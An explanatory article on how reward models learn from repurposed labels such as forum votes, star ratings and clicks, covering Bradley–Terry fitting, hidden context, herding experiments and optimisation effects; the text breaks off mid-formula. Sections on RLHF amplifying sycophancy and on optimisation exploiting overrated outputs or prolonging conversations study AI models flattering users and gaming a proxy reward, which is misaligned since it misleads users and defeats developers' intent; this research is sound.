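# What reward models learn when preference data is borrowed from labels collected for other purposes

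## How a label made for one purpose becomes a reward

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that rates the quality of an AI system's output with a single number. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that shaped ChatGPT and most chat assistants since. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for success. For example, most readers can say which of two poems about a goldfish they like better, even though no formula separates good poems from poor ones. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

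In the basic recipe, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgments of outputs and fit a reward model to those judgments. Then they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. The judgments are the expensive part. To get judgments made to order, a developer has to find annotators, usually through a data vendor, and write long instructions for them. Lambert puts one of the smaller contracts at about $500,000.

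People on the internet vote on forum answers, rate products, report abusive comments and react to messages with hearts, all for their own reasons. A developer can cheaply gather very large numbers of these judgments and treat them as signs of preference. Labels reused this way are borrowed labels, as distinct from purpose-made labels, which annotators give in order to train a reward model.

### From comparisons to a score

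In the purpose-made case an annotator reads a prompt, sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers usually boil the answer down to a preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better. To get from pairs to scores they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players from the results of their games. Every output has a reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B is

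P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A's chance of winning is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is only meaningful relative to other rewards.

During training, the reward model scores both outputs in a pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

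A chess player's rating is based on many games, but an output usually appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The reward model must also score new outputs that nobody has compared, and it must do this from the text alone. It can therefore learn only the features of content, wording, length and layout that correlated with winning, whatever actually made some outputs win.

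Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each output has a fixed true value, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two outputs follows the same logistic distribution whatever the outputs are. These assumptions may nearly hold for an annotator who reads two answers side by side, but they probably don't for forum readers who see one answer at the top of the page and the second three screens below.

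Some labels record a yes or no about a single output, such as a moderator's decision to remove a comment or leave it up, or a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can train a classifier on these labels instead of comparing pairs. The model gives each output a score r, the logistic function turns r into the probability of a "yes", and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. The score r then serves as the reward. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, acknowledge that this method suits correct-or-incorrect labels better than the pairwise loss, but they used pairs for uniformity. Sun and colleagues argue that a classifier loses nothing essential, because a reward model can pick good outputs if it ranks them correctly, even when its probabilities are inaccurate. When the labels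 are ratings on a scale, a developer can fit the reward to them directly by minimising the squared error. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with simulated scores from 1 to 10 in control tasks such as simulated walking and driving.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples N outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring outputs, often chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. There is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is, in Lambert's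 account, at best a proxy. All three methods favour outputs that score well, including those the reward model overrates.

### Who gives borrowed labels, and to whom

Some borrowed labels are closer than others to the task they are reused for. Product reviews are among the furthest. A shopper reviews a kettle to help other shoppers, and years later a developer uses the star ratings to teach a language model what good text is. A thumbs-up given inside the chatbot being trained is much closer, because the user is responding to the model's own answer to their request, although they may only have meant to say thanks. The distance matters partly because, as Lambert stresses, preference data seems to work best when it covers outputs from the model in training or its close relatives, while most borrowed labels apply to text that people wrote.

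An upvote on a forum recommends an answer, but it also earns the author reputation and helps select the people who will run the site. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down and the asker can mark one as accepted. A Stack Overflow help page describes an upvote as a signal to the community that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful". Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) explains that votes also sort good content to the top and build the reputation that gives users privileges and lets a class of editors and moderators emerge. According to Stack Overflow, an upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, while an acceptance earns the author 15 and the asker 2. Users need enough reputation before they can vote.

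Star ratings come from buyers, diners and app users, who are addressing other customers and often the seller. They want to recommend, warn, or complain about the delivery. They are rating the product, so a clumsily written review of an excellent kettle gets five stars. Reviews also lack a shared prompt. When annotators rate several answers to one question, a developer can pair the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Reviews of two different kettles don't answer a common question, so the developer must either train the reward model to predict the stars directly or construct comparisons artificially.

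A moderation flag comes from a user who reports a post or a moderator who applies the platform's rules, and both want the post taken down. The flag marks a text as unacceptable but doesn't show which of two acceptable texts is better, and a post without a flag may be harmless or may have had no readers. Askell and colleagues used a similar label, the note that Wikipedia editors often leave for other editors when they undo a bad edit they suspect was vandalism. The researchers took the affected section before and after each such repair, marked the repaired version as better, and got 1.4 million training pairs.

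Sentiment labels classify a text's attitude as positive or negative. Annotators assign them, or researchers derive them from a review's star rating, usually to build or test programs that sort opinions. A hostile review is labelled "negative" even if it is careful and well argued, so using the label as a reward favours approval over quality from the start.

People often click or react without meaning to tell anyone what they prefer. They click a link to see what is behind it, and they send a heart to a chatbot much as they would to a friend. Lambert lists time on a page, a closed tab and a repeated question among the signals that developers may use as proxies for preference, and objects that they do so without asking how these measurements interact with the setting they came from. Some clicks resemble a direct comparison. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures together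 for one prompt, and their makers fine-tune on which one the user selects, though the user may only have wanted a picture.

### Two conversions, step by step

Askell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a large stock of comparisons on which to train a reward model before giving it a small, specific set of human preferences. They took the public archive of Stack Exchange and gave every answer a score:

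score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Askell and colleagues gave a score of −1 to answers with a negative vote count. Suppose a question has two answers, and the asker accepted the first. The first has 15 upvotes, so it scores log2(15 + 1) = 4, plus 1 for being accepted, for a total of 5. The second has 3 upvotes and scores log2(3 + 1) = 2. The first answer becomes the "better" member of a preference pair and the second the "worse", each with the question printed above it. Askell and colleagues sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions where they could not, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

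The scoring formula gives some opinions more weight than others. Because it uses a logarithm, one point stands for roughly a doubling of votes. Acceptance by one person also adds a point, so an accepted answer with 7 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one with 15. Rounding gives every count from 11 to 21 the same score. An answer without votes scores 0 and loses to an answer with a single vote, whether readers thought little of it or never saw it. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so scores of 5 and 2 produce the same kind of pair as 5 and 4. In most of their experiments, the team also split each pair into two separate statements, that the winner is good and that the loser is bad, so a decent answer that lost to an excellent one was labeled bad. They did this because it carried over better to later training.

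The rule also doesn't account for when an answer was posted. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, Stack Overflow user Skeet (2009) describes a feedback loop in which an answer that already has a couple of votes is likely to find more readers than one with none, and so gathers more votes. Earlier answers therefore have an advantage. For Reddit, a site of topic-specific forums called subreddits, Askell and colleagues used an even simpler rule that treats the comment with more upvotes as the better one.

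The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) deals with the head start directly. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford built it from Reddit, where a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. They kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. Suppose a comment from nine in the morning has 40 points and one from noon has 60. The noon comment had less time to collect votes and still came out ahead, so it becomes the preferred one. Swap the totals and the pair drops out of the data, because the morning comment may owe its lead to its early start. (One line in the dataset's documentation gives the order of times in reverse, but the explanation around it and the data field for the time gap both put the preferred comment later.)

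The builders also kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and comments with a score of at least 2. They excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's own author. They took at most 50 comments per post so that a few busy threads would not dominate the dataset. That left 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, also includes Stack Exchange and has millions of rows.

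SHP's correction also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better. Each label is only an "A" or "B", but the dataset includes the scores, and its Stanford creators suggest training only on pairs with a large ratio between them, such as two to one. The time a comment was written also doesn't determine how many people saw it. The Stanford team warns that Reddit displays scores publicly and that a high score attracts further upvotes, so the labels may differ from what independent voters would have chosen. They add that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

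Both conversions lose information about the voters. Stack Exchange's public copy of its databases leaves out voting behaviour, according to Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016). An outsider therefore cannot tell whether 15 upvotes came from specialists or from people in a hurry for a fix, or whether anyone who voted on one answer had read the other. Nobody may have compared the two answers in a forum pair, whereas a purpose-made pair is labelled by someone who did. The conversions also drop each answer's position on the page, the tally displayed at the time of each vote, and the other answers competing for attention.

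*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate pictures of human values. It lists, among the assumptions behind the method, that a higher score means better behaviour. That assumption is less safe when the labels were collected for another purpose. Suppose quick answers on a forum tend to be short, and collect the most votes because they appear early. A reward model trained on the raw totals will score short answers higher even if no voter cares about brevity. A test on fresh votes from the same forum would not expose the error, because those votes would also favour short answers. Testing the model therefore requires evidence that can show whether its score tracks the quality of the output or the circumstances in which people gave the label.

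## Theory: what a reward model can and cannot recover from borrowed labels

Several research groups have modelled mathematically how people produce labels and what a reward model can learn from them. Most make the generous assumption that data is unlimited and the reward model is flexible enough to fit it perfectly, so any remaining error must come from the labels.

### Liking an output and acting on it

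A user who copies a chatbot's answer has liked it and has also bothered to copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Let Y* be 1 if the user liked the answer, and T be 1 if the user is disposed to act, for example by copying the answer. Each is 0 otherwise. The developer's log contains only their product, Y = Y* × T, which is 1 only when both are 1. The same formula fits likes and shares. It simplifies by assuming that nobody copies an answer they dislike, but a programmer may copy code and discover only after running it that it doesn't work.

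Suppose some users' scripts crash the night before a deadline, and a chatbot can reply with new code or a consoling message. Of the users who get the code, 60% like it and half of those copy it, so the copy rate is 30%. Of the users who get the consoling message, 80% like it but only 5% of those copy it, so the copy rate is 4%.

| Out of 100 users | Code answer | Consoling reply |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it and copied it | 30 | 4 |
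| Liked it and did not copy it | 30 | 76 |
| Disliked it | 40 | 20 |
| Log shows a copy | 30 | 4 |
| Log shows no copy | 70 | 96 |

A classifier trained on the log scores each reply by the log-odds of its copy rate, which gives −0.85 for the code and −3.18 for the consolation. If it were trained on what users liked, the scores would be 0.41 and 1.39. Training on copies reverses the ranking, so the resulting policy would send code to people who mostly prefer consolation.

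The table also shows why a missing click is not a negative label. Of the 96 users who did not copy the consoling reply, 76 liked it. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a failure is wrong about 79% of the uncopied consoling replies and 43% of the uncopied code answers. Because these error rates differ, no single correction can fix the whole log. Wang and colleagues draw the same contrast between factual questions, where users copy good answers to keep them, and open-ended conversation, where they rarely copy anything.

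Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) defines a propensity score as the chance that a truly positive example receives a label, given its attributes. In its example, the position of a sponsored search advert affects whether anyone clicks on it. A developer who knows the propensity can recover the true rate by dividing the observed rate by it, so 30% divided by 0.5 gives back the 60%, and 4% divided by 0.05 gives back the 80%. Without the propensity, a copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of people liked the reply and half of those copied it, or that everyone liked it and 30% copied it. The survey concludes that learning then requires additional assumptions.

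Such assumptions can still help. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that people may label the examples that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. Their classifiers improved when they allowed for this selection, even without knowing how it worked. Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates liking and acting together, and a later section describes its tests.

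### Pooling people who want different things

Forum voters have different needs, and a vote total does not show who wanted what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the criterion they were applying. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained on pairs ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an output wins against the alternatives.

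Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher reward to the output with the higher average win rate. Training adjusts an output's reward until the loss stops falling, at which point the output's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. Under the formula, the predicted chance rises with the reward, so a higher win rate must correspond to a higher reward. The proof does not use how strongly anyone preferred one output to another.

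Suppose 55% of readers prefer a joke to a piece of advice and get 1 unit of benefit from it, while the other 45% need the advice and get 10 units from it. The joke wins 55% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, but its average benefit per reader is only 0.55 units, compared with 4.5 for the advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of an imaginary college admissions assistant whose customers mostly have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

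If the advice were instead worth only 1 unit to the 45%, the votes would stay the same, but the joke would be the better choice, with an average benefit of 0.55 against 0.45. No number of comparisons can show which of the two populations cast the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method that learns from such comparisons alone gets the ranking by average benefit wrong for some population. They don't conclude that average benefit is always the better guide, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

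Halpern and colleagues review studies in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each judge instead of one are enough to work out how many people of each type there are. The time a judge takes to decide can also indicate how strong the preference is. The public vote totals on Stack Exchange and Reddit don't show which votes came from the same person or how long each person took to decide.

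The Borda ranking also depends on which outputs are being compared. If a rude reply is added to the joke and the advice, and it loses to the joke 60% of the time and to the advice 90% of the time, the joke now wins an average of 57.5% of its comparisons and the advice 67.5%. The advice moves into first place, even though no reader has changed their mind about either one. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of an existing answer can also shift the rewards. On a forum, the outputs being compared are whatever people chose to post.

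*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, there is no upper limit on the benefit RLHF can lose if the compared pairs are not drawn independently from one distribution. Forum pairs are unlikely to be drawn this way, because the rules that create them select pairs by score or posting time. However, a worst-case result is only weak evidence about the typical loss.

Turning vote totals into pairs exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose a hundred annotators compare a joke with a piece of advice, and 55 prefer the joke. A reward model trained on their labels learns a reward gap of 0.20. A forum thread in which the joke has 55 upvotes and the advice 45 produces only one pair, with the joke marked as better. If the same split recurs in a thousand threads, the joke wins in all thousand pairs, and training pushes the gap far beyond 0.20. Halpern and colleagues describe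 a similar effect in data collected to train reward models, when developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

Numerical ratings behave differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to benefits by squared error recovers the average benefit, so it would correctly favour the advice. The result applies to star ratings only if the raters are representative and the stars measure benefit. A scale from one to five can capture little of the difference in benefit between a brief smile and a solved problem.

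Hidden context also appears when a developer mixes labels that people gave for different reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. These labels were purpose-made, and annotators had clear instructions for each half. A developer who combines upvotes with moderation flags creates the same conflict but knows even less about what each person was judging.

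Real reward models also can't set each score as independently as the proof assumes, because they compute every score with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in specially constructed cases, a simple linear reward model can rank one output below another even though every judge prefers the first.

### Mistaking what a person chose from

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) defines choice set misspecification as a learner being wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot watches the purchase and assumes the shopper considered both packets, so it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

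In their model, a person picks an option c from the available set with a probability that grows with its reward r(c):

P(c) = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all available options)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The full version includes a factor for how reliably the person picks the best option, here set to 1. The learner uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that would have made the observed choice likely. The sum in the denominator covers every option the learner assumes was available, so a wrong list changes the inferred rewards.

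Suppose a thread has a quick answer, a thorough answer and a wrong answer, and the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about whether readers like thoroughness. If they do, the thorough answer is worth 2, the quick one 1 and the wrong one 0. If they don't, the quick answer is worth 1 and the others 0. A reader who saw only the quick and wrong answers upvotes the quick one. That choice has a probability of 73% under either hypothesis, so the vote is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. But a learner that assumes the reader saw all three answers calculates the probability of the vote as 24% if readers like thoroughness and 58% if they don't. It therefore lowers the probability that they like thoroughness from 50% to 30%. After ten such votes, that probability is about 0.02%.

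Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of the mistake with simulated people and robots on small grids, where the route to a goal may cross lava. They measured regret, the reward that a robot lost because it had the wrong list of options. The median regret was zero for every version, so the mistake usually did not change the robot's best plan. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and any pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped between the person and the robot.

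In the harmful cases, the person never had access to the best option. Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus that best option, and 2.06 when the person also had options the robot did not know about. A few cases with very high regret account for most of the second average. They occurred because the person's choice could be the worst item on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

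A forum could produce such a reversal. A reader upvotes the best of three poor answers, moderators later delete the other two, and better answers arrive after the reader has left. The upvote then looks like evidence that the reader preferred the worst answer on the page. Freedman and colleagues studied only simulated route choices, so their regret figures don't measure how often this happens with votes.

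### People who choose what they do not want

Even a perfect record of what people saw and did may misrepresent what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a request for more, while the guest hopes the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

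Their model applies this to someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, which plans ahead. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as it remains interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
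- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side to carry on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Therefore:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

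average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In this example, v is 2 and W is 1. A platform can lengthen sessions by making its content more moreish, which raises p, or by offering content that stays rewarding for longer, which raises q.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
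| Rewarding for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewarding for longer still | 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 |

If the average session grows from 2 items to 4, the platform can't tell from this whether users' benefit has doubled or disappeared. If p rises above 2/3 while q stays at 1/2, the user expects a net loss and stops visiting, so engagement climbs steadily until p passes 2/3 and then collapses.

The platform in this model wants to benefit its users, so greed for advertising revenue does not cause the failure. The model assumes that the reflective preferences are the real ones and that users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit.

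Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must be either more moreish (harder to stop consuming) or slower to satisfy, with less value per item. Their example of slow content is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would be enough. A chatbot could likewise prolong a conversation by being hard to leave or by taking ten turns to do a job that needs two.

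To help tell these situations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a small survey asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls with session length if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater. The platform can use the survey to decide how much to trust its much larger store of engagement data.

### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

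A reward gap of 0.20 between a joke and a piece of advice looks harmless, since it only predicts that readers choose the joke 55% of the time. Training a policy on that reward can have a much larger effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning with the usual drift penalty. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each output as follows:

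new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training pushes the policy toward higher reward, and a weaker drift penalty means a higher β. If all jokes have one reward and all pieces of advice another, training multiplies the odds of a joke by e^(β × gap). With the gap of 0.20, a policy that starts out joking half the time will joke 55% of the time at β = 1, which matches the share of readers who prefer jokes. That rises to 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20, so a narrow majority among readers can produce a policy that almost always jokes.

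With best-of-N sampling, the size of the gap may not matter. If every joke outscores every piece of advice, however slightly, the top-scoring response is a joke whenever the sample contains one. With four samples from the same starting policy, at least one is a joke 94% of the time. Real rewards also vary within each group, and a small gap has less influence when other features change the score more.

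Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation makes a trait more common if and only if the starting policy's outputs with the trait have a higher average e^(β × reward) than those without it. When optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough.

Strong optimisation can reverse which kind of reply becomes more common, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose flattering replies always score 1, while honest corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 5 once in ten. The average reward is 1 for flattery and 0.5 for correction. At β = 0.1, the exponential averages are 1.11 for flattery and 1.06 for correction, so flattery becomes more common. At β = 1, they are 2.7 and 15.7, so corrections become more common. A developer who compares only average rewards could predict the wrong outcome.

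The starting policy also matters, because this kind of optimisation reweights what the policy already does. If the policy initially jokes only 1% of the time, the gap of 0.20 at β = 10 raises the share to about 7%, compared with 88% for the policy that began at half.

Shapira and colleagues apply the condition to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. They trace the gap in average reward to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges, the gap depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, so winning most comparisons does not guarantee agreement a higher average reward. For example, nine in ten agreeing replies might beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower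 than that of correction.

The researchers tested how often three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, favour agreement in practice. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections per prompt and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets of replies, so part of the score gap may reflect tone or length.

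They also suggest why some labels may lead to more sycophancy than others. A person who writes a prompt and then judges the reply may share a misconception in the prompt and reward a reply that confirms it. An independent judge is less likely to share it. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but some borrowed labels do come from people judging replies to their own questions. Examples include an asker accepting an answer on Stack Exchange and a user giving a chatbot a thumbs-up, a signal discussed in a later section on OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

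### What more data can fix, and when the ranking survives

More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If 55% of readers prefer the joke, a sample of 100 independent judgments has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the advice will sometimes come out ahead by luck. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error is half a point and the joke wins almost every time. In the population where the advice brings 4.5 units of benefit and the joke 0.55, the larger sample makes the reward model more reliably wrong about which is more beneficial. The same happens with copies and misread options. A million more log entries would give a very precise estimate of the consoling reply's 4% copy rate, but no information about the 76 in 100 users who liked the reply without copying it.

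Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer cannot detect some biases, however long they watch. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose a tool works half the time, but its user mistakes 40% of the failures for successes. The user experiences a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%. They will behave exactly like a user who judges every result correctly and whose tool works 70% of the time, so the observer can only guess which user they are watching.

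This may not matter to a developer who only needs to pick the better tool. Suppose a second tool works 30% of the time and the same user overlooks 40% of its failures. Its apparent success rate is 58%, still below the first tool's 70%, so the ranking is correct. The ranking can be wrong if the user overlooks a larger share of one tool's failures. If the weaker tool sounds so confident that the user misses 70% of its failures, it appears to succeed 79% of the time and ranks first.

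Similar conditions apply to other biased labels. Copies rank two replies correctly if users are equally likely to copy whichever one they like. The ranking can also be correct when those rates differ somewhat. If 80% of users like the consoling reply and 60% like the code, it holds as long as users who like the code are less than 1.33 times (80/60) as likely to copy it as users who like the consolation are to copy that. In the example they were ten times as likely, so copies rank the two replies wrongly. For pooled judges, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every output, independently and without unusual gaps. The joke and the advice do not meet this condition because opinions about the advice vary far more. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, session length is a nearly correct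 guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item.

A developer cannot verify these conditions by collecting more of the same labels, but can sometimes do so by intervening. Biechy and colleagues consider users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results from an option they already believe in. An observer can expose the bias by making that option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user will abandon it and a biased one will probably keep choosing it. It is an open question whether long observation without intervention could also reveal this bias. If a user misreads results at a fixed rate, regardless of what they believe, even a run of forced failures may reveal nothing.

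## Field experiments on how votes, stars and clicks are given

Mathematical models can show that a label may mislead, but not how much real labels do. Economists, computer scientists and marketing researchers have measured this by watching people vote, rate and click, often years before anyone trained a chatbot on such data. None of them trained a reward model, and their subjects mostly judged things people had written or made, so any lesson for reward models is an inference from how the labels arise.

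### Votes that follow other votes

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because it happened to get up-votes early. Vote totals alone can't separate the two explanations, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on a Reddit-like social news site that they could not name. Over five months, they gave some new comments an arbitrary up-vote, gave others an arbitrary down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013). Only 4,049 comments received a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote, according to Observatório da Imprensa.

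In *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Aral reports that the first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. Later readers did not correct the boost, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average score was 1.9. Fake down-votes led to more down-votes, but also to up-votes from readers who apparently thought the comment deserved better, and the two effects cancelled out in the final scores.

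The team observed the same users repeatedly, so it could check whether a visible vote raised scores only by drawing more generous voters. Both kinds of fake vote increased turnout, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that there was little evidence of a different type of person turning out. Instead, the same groups of users changed how often they voted up. This influence of visible votes on later ones is called herding, and it varied by topic. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun and general news.

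The leniency towards down-voted comments may have been specific to that site. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, about a third of them controls. Their program cast random votes and recorded the scores four days later.

| Effect on average final score | Comments, unnamed site | Posts, Reddit | Comments, Reddit |
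|---|---|---|---|
| Fake up-vote | +25% | +11% | No significant rise |
| Fake down-vote | No lasting effect | −5% | −37% |

The unnamed site listed comments by recency, so a fake vote changed only the score that readers saw. On Reddit, a vote also moves the item up or down the page. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to this visibility, and they suspect that one down-vote was enough to push some comments out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default. Their percentages therefore mix herding with position bias, the tendency of items shown higher to collect more votes regardless of quality. A few very high-scoring posts also strongly affect the averages, since half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less.

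Random votes like these would add noise but not bias to a reward model's training data, because they fall equally on good and bad comments. Real first votes aren't random, because they come from whoever reads the thread early. Herding amplifies them, so a reward model trained on the totals would probably learn an exaggerated version of early readers' taste. In most pairs the effect should be small. A 25% rise on an average of 1.9 is about half a vote, which can decide a close pair but not one where the winner has twice the loser's score, the margin that SHP's creators suggest for their Reddit dataset. Comments whose scores snowball are a harder problem, because a filter for large margins selects them. An early down-vote could also keep a Reddit comment out of SHP by holding its score below the minimum of 2.

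Names influence votes too. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) compared votes from users who could and could not see who had written a comment. For every comment, the site hid the author's identity from a random 5% of viewers (Taylor, 2014, *New Working Paper*). Identity cues accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with commenters' output, reputation and reciprocity, according to the summary in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024). A reward model is normally given the text without the name. If well-known users share a recognisable style, the model could learn to reward that style when voters were responding to the person.

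*Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that herding affects ratings less when consumers have enough outside information about a product. A programmer who can test an answer by running its code may therefore be less prone to herding than a reader of relationship advice, who has no comparable way to judge quality.

When herding occurs, collecting more votes does not necessarily correct it. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model raters who adjust their own opinion towards the displayed average. If the size of the adjustment depends on both the rater's opinion and the displayed average, the same item's rating can settle at several different values depending on where it started.

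### Separating position from herding

An answer at the top of a page attracts votes because people see it, and attracts more because they see its votes. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove both effects from existing data. They ask how people would have voted on the same text at a different position and with an even split of earlier votes. Their model gives the chance that a vote is positive as

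P(up-vote) = logistic(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

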